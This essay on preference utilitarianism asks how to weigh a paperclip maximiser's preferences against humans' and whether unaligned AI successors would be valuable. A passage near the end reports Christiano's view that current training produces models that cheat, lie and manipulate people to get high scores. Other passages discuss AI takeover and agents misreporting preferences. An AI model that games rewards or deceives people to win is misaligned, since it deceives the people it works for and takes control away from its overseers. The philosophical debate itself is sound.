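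Wei Dai mentions an approach of Hanson's that also counts the preferences of people who could exist but never will. But if we give equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences, they cancel out. For each possible agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, there is another that wants as few as possible.

The argument from drift works best if we count everyone who ever exists. Paperclip lovers who will live 100 generations from now then already have a claim on us, and we may have to save some steel for them. If we count only people alive at the time of each decision, we can ignore them until they are born. If we only ever count people alive today, their preferences will never count in their own right, though we might still choose to care about them. Most people think it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste that will poison somebody in 2,500 years, so they already give some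 weight to the preferences of people who don't exist yet. Few of them would save steel in case those people want paperclips, though this may only be because they don't expect anyone to want them.

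## Adding up preferences across the universe

Giving equally strong preferences equal weight requires some way to tell when two preferences are equally strong. Harsanyi's method for this, imaginative empathy, helps little with a paperclip maximiser. It helps even less with cosmic preference maximisation, which applies preference utilitarianism to all the agents and resources in the universe.

### Why preferences need a common scale

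An agent's choices, including its choices between gambles, don't determine the scale or zero point of its utility function. If *U* represents the maximiser's preferences, so does *aU* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

The shift *b* adds the same amount to every outcome, so it doesn't affect which one is best, but the stretch *a* can. Suppose an operation for Ben is worth 100 units on his scale, and the same money would buy 1,000 paperclips. If each paperclip is worth one unit to the maximiser, we should buy the paperclips, but if each is worth a hundredth of a unit, we should pay for the operation. We can't tell from the maximiser's behaviour which figure is right.

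MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss ways to choose the stretch using only the utility functions themselves. They are mainly interested in people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same. The simplest method is range normalisation, which replaces *U*(*x*) with

(*U*(*x*) − *U*ₘᵢₙ) / (*U*ₘₐₓ − *U*ₘᵢₙ),

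so that every agent's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Variance normalisation uses

(*U*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the agent's average utility across all the options, weighted by how likely each option is to come up, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread around that average.

These methods can give quite different results. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. Ivy loves five of them and hates the other five. Ned loves one, hates one, and places the other eight halfway between. Range normalisation makes the gap between best and worst equal to 1 for both of them. Under variance normalisation, the gap is 2 for Ivy and about 4.5 for Ned. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, partly because range normalisation favours people like Ivy. Her full weight is at stake in about half of all choices between two outcomes,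 while Ned's hardly ever is.

They also give a geometrical argument. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has no influence on the total, so we could measure an agent's say by how far its utility function is from indifference. Equal say requires equal variance if we use the ordinary notion of distance, but equal ranges if we measure distance by the largest single difference.

Whichever method we use, we have to apply it to all the choices that might come up together, not to each one separately. Otherwise, if we had to choose between one paperclip and Ben's eyesight, the two would tie because each is somebody's best available outcome. MacAskill and colleagues also show that normalising each choice separately can require us to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

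These methods may not measure how strongly agents want things. MacAskill and colleagues allow that the methods might instead be a fair way to limit the influence of agents with extreme preferences, or a workable convention if there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that such methods can give a thermostat the same weight as a complex mind and ignore the feelings we usually use to judge how much someone wants something. For example, the methods would give Carlsmith's longing maximiser and his unconscious factory the same score.

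The methods also rely on agents reporting their preferences honestly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about related work with the same three researchers, notes that no reasonable normalisation is immune to lying unless it lets one agent dictate the result. For example, someone who quite likes a compromise can improve the chances of their first choice by pretending to hate the compromise, and a maximiser would have no scruples about doing this.

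### A goal with no upper limit

Range normalisation requires a best possible outcome, and for a maximiser there may not be one. If we set an arbitrary limit of 10³⁰ paperclips, a trillion paperclips score 10⁻¹⁸. If we raise the limit to 10⁴⁰, they score 10⁻²⁸. As the limit rises, the score of any particular number of paperclips shrinks towards zero, and so does the maximiser's influence on the total.

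Variance normalisation can sometimes work even when the possible number of paperclips has no upper limit. Suppose the chance of one trillion paperclips is 1/2, the chance of two trillion is 1/4, the chance of three trillion is 1/8, and so on. The standard deviation is only about 1.4 trillion. But if the amounts are instead two trillion, four trillion, eight trillion and so on, with the same chances, each possibility adds another trillion to the average. The average is then infinite, and the formula doesn't work.

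We could use a utility function that levels off as the number of paperclips grows, but it would describe a more cautious agent than a true maximiser, which would give up a guaranteed trillion paperclips for a 1% chance of 101 trillion.

A more natural solution is to count only the paperclips that somebody could make. If agents can only reach a finite amount of matter, there is a maximum. But then the maximiser's weight depends on how much matter is within reach. If we discovered ten times as much metal within reach, each paperclip would count for a tenth as much as before, while the strength of Ben's wish to see would presumably stay the same.

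### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) gives a more everyday version in which some people get so much happiness from spending money that everyone else ought to hand over their income.

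If each paperclip is worth one unit and nobody else's utility rises above 100, the maximiser is a utility monster. Range normalisation prevents this, because moving the maximiser from its worst outcome to its best then adds no more to the total than moving Ben from his worst to his best.

Parfit replied to Nozick that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives. But he thought a similar problem arises from very large populations, which are easy to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the problem real. They coin the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might be cheaper to run than a human, think thousands of times faster, feel more intense pleasure or copy itself at will.

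*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates two ways to outweigh humans. One individual might gain more than any human could from the same resources, or a great many ordinary individuals might outweigh us by their numbers. The distinction matters for the maximiser because range normalisation stops a single agent from counting as a utility monster but doesn't stop a large number of agents from outweighing us together.

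### Eight billion people and one maximiser

Suppose there are eight billion humans and one maximiser, and each human needs a trillionth (10⁻¹²) of all the resources in the universe to have everything they want. After range normalisation, a human scores 1 with that share and 0 without it. The maximiser's score is the fraction of all resources that becomes paperclips.

Giving a human their share adds 1 to the total and costs the maximiser only 10⁻¹², so the humans come first. Together they need

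8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.008,

or 0.8% of everything. Nobody else wants the rest, so the maximiser gets 99.2%.

This is almost the reverse of Nozick's example. His utility monster gets everything because it is so efficient at turning resources into utility, whereas the maximiser needs a trillion times as many resources as a human to gain the same amount of utility. The maximiser receives nearly everything only because the humans already have all they can use. If resources were divided equally instead, each human would get about 125 times as much as they could use, and the maximiser would get about one eight-billionth of the total.

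But real people usually care at least slightly about what happens to the rest of the universe. Suppose each human puts one billionth of their utility on how the remaining 99.2% is used, and they all want the same thing, such as leaving it wild. To decide the fate of almost the whole universe, each of them would accept only about a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything they want for themselves, which is smaller than the risk people take when they drive a few miles.

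Eight billion people at one billionth each add up to 8, while the maximiser can gain at most 0.992 from the remainder. The humans therefore outweigh it by about 8 to 1, and the remainder stays wild.

This result depends on the humans agreeing. If they split evenly into nine camps, each with its own plan and no interest in the others' plans, each camp's plan scores about 0.89 and the paperclips win. The result also depends on there being only one maximiser, because copies of it would all want the same paperclips, and one universe of paperclips would satisfy them all.

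| Who has a view about the remainder | Score for paperclips | Score for the best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One maximiser, and humans who agree | 0.992 | 8 |
| One maximiser, and humans in nine equal camps | 0.992 | 0.89 |
| Eight copies, and humans who agree | 7.94 | 8 |
| Nine copies, and humans who agree | 8.93 | 8 |

With nine copies, the maximisers get the remainder. With more than about a trillion copies, they would also get the humans' shares, because turning one human's share into paperclips would add more to the total than that human would lose. If a copy used a thousandth of what a human needs, a trillion copies would use only 0.1% of all resources.

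### The trouble with copying

If every agent gets equal weight, any agent that can copy itself can give its own preferences more weight. The ninth copy doesn't want paperclips more strongly than the original did, and making it gives us no new evidence about how good paperclips are. Yet under equal weighting, adding that copy changes what we ought to do with 99.2% of the universe. The humans would have the same incentive to multiply, and both sides might waste a lot of resources trying to outnumber each other.

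Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves before an election, anyone who did so might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. If nine maximisers likewise shared the weight of one, the score for paperclips would drop back to 0.992, and the humans would win again.

However, sharing weight is a bad rule for other purposes. Torturing nine conscious copies would presumably be about nine times as bad as torturing one, and it would be deeply wrong to divide each copy's pain by nine because of how the copies were made. The maximiser could also easily evade the rule by making each new machine slightly different, perhaps by giving it a faint interest in staples.

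We could count each copy's pain in full and divide only the weight of its wishes about the rest of the universe. But when eight billion humans independently want the rest of the universe left wild, we count that wish eight billion times. If nine maximisers had evolved independently on different planets, it would be hard to justify giving each of them a ninth of the usual weight. The problem with the copies seems to be that somebody made them to change the result of the count.

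The best response may be to limit copying rather than to give the copies' preferences less weight. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict this, or require parents to put down a deposit large enough to support the children. Such rules would not imply that any baby mattered less than others. Limits on copying might work between neighbours, but nobody can enforce them on agents in a distant galaxy.

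### Distant crowds

Paperclips satisfy a maximiser's preference even if it never learns about them, so a trillion distant maximisers affect the total as much as a trillion nearby ones. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that most utilitarians would accept this. The commenter saw little reason to make paperclips for unconscious maximisers shut in a box, even if they were 99.99% of all agents, but thought it would be different if they felt sad.

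The problem depends on how common maximisers are, so a bigger universe doesn't automatically make it worse. Suppose the universe turns out to be a million times larger than we thought, with a million times as many maximisers. Each maximiser then gets only a millionth as much from any given pile of paperclips, because the best possible outcome contains a million times as many paperclips. This cancels out the increase in the number of maximisers. The humans lose their shares only when there is more than about one maximiser for every human-sized share of resources.

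This reassurance doesn't extend to agents with narrower goals. The utility of Carlsmith's maximisers who want one particular patch of desert turned into paperclips depends entirely on that patch. If the patch contains one part in 10¹⁵ of all resources, one such maximiser has as much influence over it as 10¹⁵ ordinary ones. Range normalisation therefore gives great influence to agents who care about only one small thing, and a large enough universe might contain many agents obsessed with any given place.

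Barnett's argument about AIs with preferences of their own, which he also makes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, might seem to give a preference utilitarian less reason to care who controls our part of the universe. If a maximiser took over and got what it wanted, that would be at least somewhat good.

A participant in a 2025 online discussion accepted this but argued that preference utilitarians should still be very choosy. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, far more agents exist outside our reach than within it, and many of them may care about what happens here. A maximiser that takes over our region satisfies its own preferences but leaves nearly all of the others as they were. A preference utilitarian could use the same matter to satisfy far more preferences.

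Suppose that of every 1,000 distant agents with equally strong views about our galaxy, 300 want it to contain happy creatures, 100 want nobody to touch it, and five want paperclips. Happy creatures would then be 60 times as good as paperclips. The participant thought the value of different futures could easily vary by many orders of magnitude. Only someone who thinks any use of resources is as good as any other, provided somebody once wanted it, could be indifferent between them.

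The argument doesn't clearly favour humans over AIs, as the participant also recognised. It favours whoever would try hardest to satisfy everybody, and most humans don't plan to do that. It also depends on what the distant agents want, and we know almost nothing about that. If paperclip maximisers turned out to be common, a preference utilitarian would choose to make paperclips.

### Agents who will never exist

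A maximiser may have a claim on us even if it never exists. Suppose we have 100 tonnes of steel, enough for 100 million one-gram paperclips, and we could use ten tonnes of it to build a maximiser. The maximiser would turn the other 90 tonnes into 90 million paperclips and then run out of steel. It would prefer that we had never built it and had made 100 million paperclips ourselves. If we want to satisfy that preference, we should make the paperclips and not build the maximiser.

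One of Carlsmith's objections to preference utilitarianism, which he repeats in *Being nicer than Clippy*, is that we would have to satisfy the preferences of agents who never exist. Many possible agents would be content not to exist as long as they got what they wanted. Any ranking of possible worlds belongs to some possible agent, so we would have to satisfy every ranking. Hedonists don't have this problem, because someone who never exists cannot feel pleasure.

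If all possible agents get equal weight, each agent's preferences are cancelled out by those of an agent who wants the opposite, as they were under Hanson's approach. We can avoid this by giving some possible agents more weight, perhaps those more likely to exist, but then our choice of weights determines the answer.

We could instead count an agent's preferences only in worlds where the agent exists. Building the maximiser would then produce a satisfied preference, and making the paperclips ourselves would produce none. On this view, we should build it, even though it would prefer that we had made the ten tonnes of steel into paperclips.

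### Minds that are easy to please

If creating satisfied agents is good, we could do it with far fewer resources by creating agents other than maximisers. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a digital mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or one that wants someone to press a certain red button at least once. After range normalisation, the second mind's score rises from 0 to 1 as soon as somebody presses the button.

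If such a mind needs only a billionth of the resources a human needs, each human's share could support a billion of these minds, all completely satisfied. A preference utilitarian who wants the largest total should therefore replace the humans with them. The same reasoning applies to the maximiser, because giving it everything in the universe would add at most 1 to its score, while the same resources could support about 10²¹ minds that are glad about the stars. Maximising preference satisfaction across the universe therefore seems likely to fill it with tiny, contented machines and leave no space for paperclips.

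Anyone who dismisses a wish for fourteen stars as too silly to count has given up the claim that the content of a preference doesn't matter, and can hardly use that claim to defend a wish for paperclips. We could also require that the agent endorse its wish, or feel joy when it comes true. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet these requirements, and could even have human wishes for love, knowledge and achievement that take few resources to satisfy in virtual reality.

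The blogger niplav (2023) describes a similar problem with human beings. If we could select embryos that would grow into people who very strongly wanted to have been born, a preference utilitarian who cares about possible people should fill the world with them, even though they might not be especially happy. Whatever satisfied this wish most efficiently might resemble a microscopic web of diamond more than a person. niplav also imagines a preference for as many physical copies of itself as possible to exist. Anyone who promised to satisfy each new copy would end up filling the universe with them.

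Another response is to deny that creating satisfied agents is good. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If that is right, we have no reason to create minds that are glad about the stars. But a strict version of this view implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. The view also doesn't help once somebody else has created the minds, because we should then make them happy too.

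niplav thinks that counting only the preferences of agents who already exist puts pressure on us to freeze those preferences, because agents with stable goals generally want to keep them. But we usually want people to be able to reflect and change their minds.

### Changing the preference instead of the world

If someone has a banana but wants an apple, we can satisfy them by fetching an apple or by making them want the banana. The philosopher Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that nothing in preference utilitarianism favours fetching the apple, because what counts is that preferences match the world, and either method produces a match.

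Zinke thinks changing preferences is sometimes right. In her example, Ann is a teenager who desperately wants to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix. Her parents might reasonably try to interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé Ben wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so the only way to satisfy both is to change what one of them wants.

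But Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will be delighted about it. A preference utilitarian should apparently plug everyone in, whether or not they agree to it.

People could object that they strongly want nobody to tamper with their wishes. Zinke replies that the machine could first remove that desire and then change all the others. The same method would overcome the maximiser's resistance to changes in its goal.

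With eight billion humans and one maximiser, we could satisfy everyone's preferences in at least two ways. We could make the maximiser love the world exactly as it is, or we could make all the humans love only paperclips and then turn the universe into paperclips. Most people would consider the first outcome a success and the second the loss of everything worthwhile. But both give the same total, so a preference utilitarian who allows both methods has no reason to prefer the first beyond the smaller effort it requires.

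Zinke considers a rule of satisfying people's actual preferences first, and changing them only if they are unrealistic or conflict with each other. This rule would keep most of us out of the machine. But she sees no way to justify it within preference utilitarianism, since it seems to rest on the value of people's autonomy. The rule also wouldn't protect the maximiser, which wants more paperclips than it can ever have and whose preferences conflict with nearly everybody else's.

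A preference utilitarian can give a better answer by continuing to count what agents wanted before the change, like the young Russian's wish for the peasants to have his land. Rewiring the maximiser would then add a new satisfied preference but leave the old one unsatisfied. But on this view, we might have to keep satisfying wishes that nobody has any more.

### Counting only frustration

Some people think that an unsatisfied preference is bad but a satisfied one is merely not bad, just as paying off a debt is no better than never having borrowed. This view, called antifrustrationism, says that we should minimise frustration. It gives us no reason to create a mind that is glad about the stars, because that mind's satisfaction would add no value.

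After range normalisation, we can measure an agent's frustration as 1 minus its score. If the maximiser gets 99.2% of the universe, its frustration is 0.008. Antifrustrationism therefore implies that building it was a mistake, even if it gets nearly everything it wants. That seems sensible for paperclip maximisers, but it also implies that nearly all human births are mistakes, since hardly anyone has every wish satisfied. Carlsmith notes that these views imply that nothing at all would be better than a utopia in which someone gets a single papercut.

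Antifrustrationism also doesn't solve the problem of copying. For a fixed set of agents, the outcome with the least frustration is always the one with the most satisfaction. If nine copies of the maximiser already exist and the remainder stays wild, their total frustration is 9. If the remainder becomes paperclips, the copies' frustration falls to 0.07 and the humans' rises to 8, for a total of about 8.07, so antifrustrationism still favours the paperclips. The antifrustrationist has a strong reason to stop the maximiser from making copies, but if it makes them anyway, their frustration becomes a reason to give it what it wants.

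### Finding preferences in physics

All these calculations begin with a list of agents and what they want. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to produce this list from a purely physical description of a world. He uses cellular automata, which are simple model worlds made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines its next state. The description of such a world does not identify any agents.

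Oesterheld therefore treats every finite pattern of cells, at every moment, as a possible agent. To find out what a pattern *s* wants, he asks what somebody who chose to put that pattern there would probably have been trying to achieve. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each utility function *u*:

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*).

*P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick the pattern *s*. *P*(*u*) is how plausible the goal *u* is before we look at the pattern. Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler goals, and doesn't think it needs to exclude evil or banal ones. *P*(*s*) is the overall probability of the pattern.

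Suppose the only two possible goals are maximising paperclips, with a prior probability of 1%, and caring about nothing, with a prior probability of 99%. Someone who wanted paperclips would choose a certain paperclip factory with a probability of one in a thousand, and someone who cared about nothing would choose it with a probability of one in a billion. The probability that the factory wants paperclips is then more than 99.9%. Someone who wanted paperclips would choose a certain rock with a probability of only one in a trillion, and someone who cared about nothing would choose it with a probability of one in a billion. The probability that the rock wants paperclips is then about one in 100,000.

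A pattern's welfare in a complete history of the world, *h*, is the average of *u*(*h*) over all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time step *i*:

*W*(*h*) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *s* at time *i*) × *u*(*h*).

The best history is the one with the highest total. Patterns that never occur in a history don't count in it, so this version leaves out agents who never exist.

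Oesterheld points out that the formula doesn't put different agents' utilities on a common scale. Replacing *u* with 2*u* describes the same preferences but doubles their weight. He suggests that utilities between 0 and 1 would be especially suitable, which is a kind of range normalisation. The total may also be infinite. He would then compare two histories by adding up the differences between them, though the result can depend on the order of addition. Nobody could calculate the total, even for a simple model world.

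Adding up preferences across the universe makes copying more of a problem. The formula counts each pattern again at every time step, so a maximiser that lasts a million steps counts about a million times. A machine made of 20 cells also contains more than a million smaller patterns, and each extra cell doubles that number. If many of those patterns still look like paperclip factories, a maximiser could count for more simply by growing.

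Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. In the example with the factory and the rock, 100,000 rocks would have about as much weight as one factory, and most planets have far more rocks than factories. Even a paperclip would count slightly as wanting paperclips, since somebody who wanted paperclips might well have put it there. A universe with 10³⁰ paperclips could then score highly partly because the paperclips themselves would count as preferring it. niplav similarly objects that if preferences are judged purely by behaviour, any physical system at rest would seem to have got what it wanted. Oesterheld accepts that such problems might lead people to revise or abandon his formalisation.

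## What a universe of paperclips would be worth

Adding up preferences makes the maximiser compete with everyone else who wants the same steel, so it is hard to tell whether its success would be worth anything in itself. *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* removes most of that competition with a thought experiment. You have to choose between two outcomes. In one, all life in the solar system, and presumably in the universe, dies except for an intelligent machine that makes paperclips. In the other, the machine dies too. To show how much they value the machine, anyone who would save it must then choose between it and a single bacterium, a thriving population of trilobites, or a population of australopithecines, early relatives of humans.

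### The maximiser or nothing

Many of the participants' reasons had little to do with what the machine wants. One participant would save the machine because humans invented paperclips, so a universe full of them would be a kind of memorial. But a mindless factory could make the same memorial. Others would destroy the machine because it might stop intelligent life from evolving again or turn beautiful things into paperclips. We can set these reasons aside by supposing that the universe will otherwise stay lifeless and dull for ever.

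Carl Shulman, who later wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, thought that the maximiser's existence would still be better than nothing. He suggested giving some weight to several theories of what is good. On desire theories, the maximiser does well because its desires can be satisfied. It can also sense, learn and grow, which might count as good on objective list theories. It would also make scientific and technical discoveries, which some philosophers value as achievements. He thought its existence could be good or bad according to hedonism, depending on what sort of mind is best at making paperclips. But he thought the maximiser would fall far short of the best use of the same resources.

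Suppose someone gives hedonism a weight of 50%, desire theories 30% and achievement 20%. A maximiser that feels nothing might score 0 for pleasure, 1 for desire and 1 for achievement. Its weighted total would then be 0.5, compared with 0 for an empty universe.

Wei Dai replied that desires can also go unsatisfied. Even if the maximiser turned everything within reach into paperclips, it might want paperclips in other parts of the multiverse where it could never make any. If unsatisfied desires are bad rather than neutral, a universe with the maximiser might be worse than an empty one. In the example, changing its score for desire from 1 to −1 lowers the total to −0.1.

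Who is right is hard to settle because the answer depends on where we put zero on the maximiser's utility scale. When we divided resources among a fixed set of agents, we could add any number to one agent's utilities without affecting which outcome was best. But if the agent doesn't exist in one of the outcomes, adding a number can change which is best. Suppose the maximiser's success scores 5 and an empty universe scores 0. If we lower the maximiser's whole scale by 10, it makes the same choices, but its success now scores −5 and the empty universe scores higher.

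Wanting to exist doesn't show that a life contains more satisfaction than frustration. A miserable person may choose to stay alive because their children need them. Similarly, if we asked the maximiser, it would choose to survive because nobody else would be left to make paperclips.

Another participant thought the maximiser's life would not be worth living. They judged this by whether they would enjoy living it themselves, after any changes to their own mind they would accept. A critic compared this to refusing to buy your friends vanilla ice cream because you like chocolate. The participant replied that a fairer comparison was a friend who asks for cocaine. However, cocaine is a bad present largely because it damages other things the friend wants, and the maximiser wants only paperclips.

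One participant was tempted to destroy the machine because, if it had any value at all, somebody might argue that enough maximisers were worth more than a few humans. This tactical worry is a reason to be careful about how we add up value, but it doesn't show that a single maximiser is worthless. Another participant would have saved the machine, but thought saving it mattered so little that a small chance of some third outcome could easily change the choice.

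### Minds the maximiser might create

A maximiser might also create minds that matter without aiming to, as evolution did. A blogger on computer systems design argues that a wide range of ambitious goals would lead a machine to do this. Paperclips can't defend themselves, and the maximiser can't foresee every natural disaster or rival, so it needs flexible intelligence to protect them. A central brain would be too slow, because no signal travels faster than light. If the brain were near the Sun, a guard at the next closest star would wait more than eight years for an answer. The maximiser would therefore put capable minds wherever it had paperclips to protect. These minds would learn different things and specialise in local conditions, so they would become distinct individuals even though they all wanted paperclips.

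Readers suggested that these minds might feel nothing, or feel terrible. One reader would prefer an empty universe to one full of minds constantly anxious about their jobs. Another pointed out that torment might be the quickest way to get paperclips made. The blogger asked what "torment" would mean in a mind that had not evolved as ours did. That is a fair question, but it is just as hard to say what happiness would mean in such a mind.

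Some researchers who study the risk of vast future suffering worry that a maximiser might build workers that feel pain, since pain may have evolved because it is a simple and effective way to guide behaviour. Humans evolved empathy when they had to get along with one another, but a machine with no rivals would have no such reason to care how its workers felt.

The value of these minds is also separate from the value of satisfying the maximiser's preference. Suppose the maximiser employs happy guards for a billion years, and then an accident destroys every paperclip. A hedonist would say the project had gone well, although the maximiser had failed completely. But if the maximiser succeeds, it will eventually melt down every guard it no longer needs.

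The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that by-products like these would add up to much. He thinks that even if an AI wanted to create objects that happened to be conscious and have valuable experiences, their total value would probably be too small to matter morally, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good. Suppose the maximiser spends 1% of its resources on guards, and the guards' lives contain a thousandth of the value that the same resources could have produced in minds designed to flourish. The guards then provide only 1/100,000 of the value that was possible. That might still be an enormous amount, and much better than nothing, but almost all the value the universe could have held would be lost.

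### Christiano's good successors

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to leave in charge of the universe. He began by distinguishing an AI's *being* good (it is a moral patient, for example because it can suffer) from its *wanting* good (satisfying its preferences would be morally desirable). If Carlsmith's longing maximiser can suffer, we shouldn't mistreat her, but it doesn't follow that we should let her decide what happens to the galaxy. Christiano worried that compassionate people would argue for kindness to AIs and end up approving of whatever the AIs chose to do. For the long-run future, he thinks what an AI wants matters much more than whether it is a moral patient.

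He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what humans want. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. If extinction is worth a positive amount *e*, perhaps because other intelligent life would eventually use the stars, the threshold rises to 0.9 + 0.1*e*.

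When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building them. He said that more thought might move this figure down to 0% or above 90%. Even if 25% is the right average, we can't tell from it whether any unaligned AI would be a good successor. One in four might be as good as an aligned AI and the rest worthless, or each might be worth a quarter as much as an aligned AI, in which case none would pass his test.

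People who are optimistic about unaligned AIs often think of them as our children, who will spread through the universe and make their own strange kind of art. Christiano thinks we could just as well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own strange kind of profit. He thinks neither comparison is remotely accurate, and uses the company mainly to show how much the comparison with children assumes. He also warns that companies will be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic. An AI with PepsiCo's goals might be better than humans at appearing human, and anyone who doubted that it deserved sympathy would look like a monster. But he accepts that people can also be terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy.

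Newer evidence has made Christiano more worried about what AIs will want. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he now argues that our training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. A galaxy that an AI had filled with high scores doesn't sound much better than a galaxy of paperclips.

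Christiano's case for welcoming some unaligned AIs starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he wouldn't want one country to ruin another. Our position towards an unaligned AI may be similar, since we have all the power only because we got here first. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did. But he thinks the real situation almost certainly differs from that one, which makes it very confusing.

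Christiano illustrates the argument with a plan in which we simulate the evolution of life until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then let that civilisation take over our world. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own planet and get someone else's, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation might keep its own planet and take another as well, so we would first test whether the simulated civilisation was willing to make the same offer to others. We might be taking such a test ourselves, which would give us a selfish reason to be generous. Christiano calls this "completely insane" and says it would be a hopeless way to build an AI in practice. But if the reasoning is right, a civilisation doesn't need to share our values in detail to be a good successor. A paperclip maximiser would fail the test, because it would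 give up a planet only if it expected more paperclips in return.

Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, we could keep thinking about what we want and hand over control later if that seemed best. If we hand over control now, we may never get it back. He sees a good successor as a plausible second choice if alignment proves too difficult.

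Christiano's essay treats the desire to maximise paperclips as pathological and never suggests that such a machine would be a good successor. One reader told him that maximisers were "not really that bad", because humanity would at least leave a permanent mark on the universe. Christiano agreed that paperclips would be better than extinction, so he would presumably save the machine in the 2013 thought experiment. But he pointed out that even if a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and a flourishing future, avoiding it would be nearly as important. Another reader thought that a worthless AI that kept expanding could be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because it might take over places where valuable alien life would otherwise exist.

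### Barnett's case that unaligned AIs may be as good as us

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay from 2024. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that we should fill the universe with as much happiness or preference satisfaction as possible. A total utilitarian gives no extra weight to human preferences. An AI that takes over will presumably satisfy its own preferences, whereas an aligned AI will satisfy ours. A utilitarian has no clear reason to favour aligned AIs unless they would produce more happiness or preference satisfaction.

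People usually reply that a universe run by unaligned AIs would contain little or no consciousness. Barnett answers that even paperclip maximisers could be conscious and enjoy making paperclips. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is, in itself, much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, yet getting the watch can still be good for the person. He also notes that octopuses and humans are both widely believed to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it is probably not a rare accident that only humans would bother to recreate.

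The wristwatch comparison supports counting a conscious maximiser's satisfaction, but it doesn't show how much satisfaction there would be. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers. If there were only one maximiser instead, a universe of paperclips might satisfy only one agent.

Some humans want to create more happy beings, which is also a possible reason to think aligned AIs would do better, but Barnett thinks it is a weak one. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wild habitat than build a data centre full of happy minds on it. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs trained largely on human writing might pick up our moral ideas without all of our anti-utilitarian ones, so they could even be more utilitarian than we are.

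Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett was comparing the wrong things. He expects most of the value in the future to come from people or AIs who deliberately create good lives, because this would produce far more value per unit of computing power than ordinary economic activity. Even a small share of resources spent on altruistic projects could therefore matter most. Barnett answered that an AI that gives itself bliss for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that gives the same bliss to somebody else. Greenblatt responded that selfish agents have little reason to create more agents, so ten billion selfish humans, for example, would use a galaxy very inefficiently.

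Another critic offered a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humans between them hold a thousand, including the critic's own. An aligned AI gives each of these a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has *S* values, drawn at random from the million. The chance that the critic's value is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*. Its expected weight is therefore

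(*S* / 1,000,000) × (1 / *S*) = 1 / 1,000,000.

By the critic's standards, the aligned AI is a thousand times better, however many values the unaligned one has.

Barnett denies that utilitarianism is like a random draw from a million values. Creating lots of good experiences is a fairly simple aim, and he thinks many kinds of conscious being might come to adopt it. If there is an even chance that it appears among an unaligned AI's thousand values, its expected weight is 1/2,000, half of what an aligned AI would give it. The critic doubts that the chance is so high. Some humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and current AIs may have nothing comparable. In standard training, an algorithm adjusts the AI to improve its score, but the AI doesn't receive the score as an input, so it is unclear how it could experience the score as pleasant or painful.

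A literal paperclip maximiser would do as badly as possible in the critic's model, because it gives paperclips a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Barnett doesn't expect anyone to build one. He thinks AIs trained on human data will probably want things similar to what humans want, so much of his case concerns less extreme machines. But if Christiano is right that training produces AIs that care about high scores, the AIs companies build may be less like us than Barnett expects.

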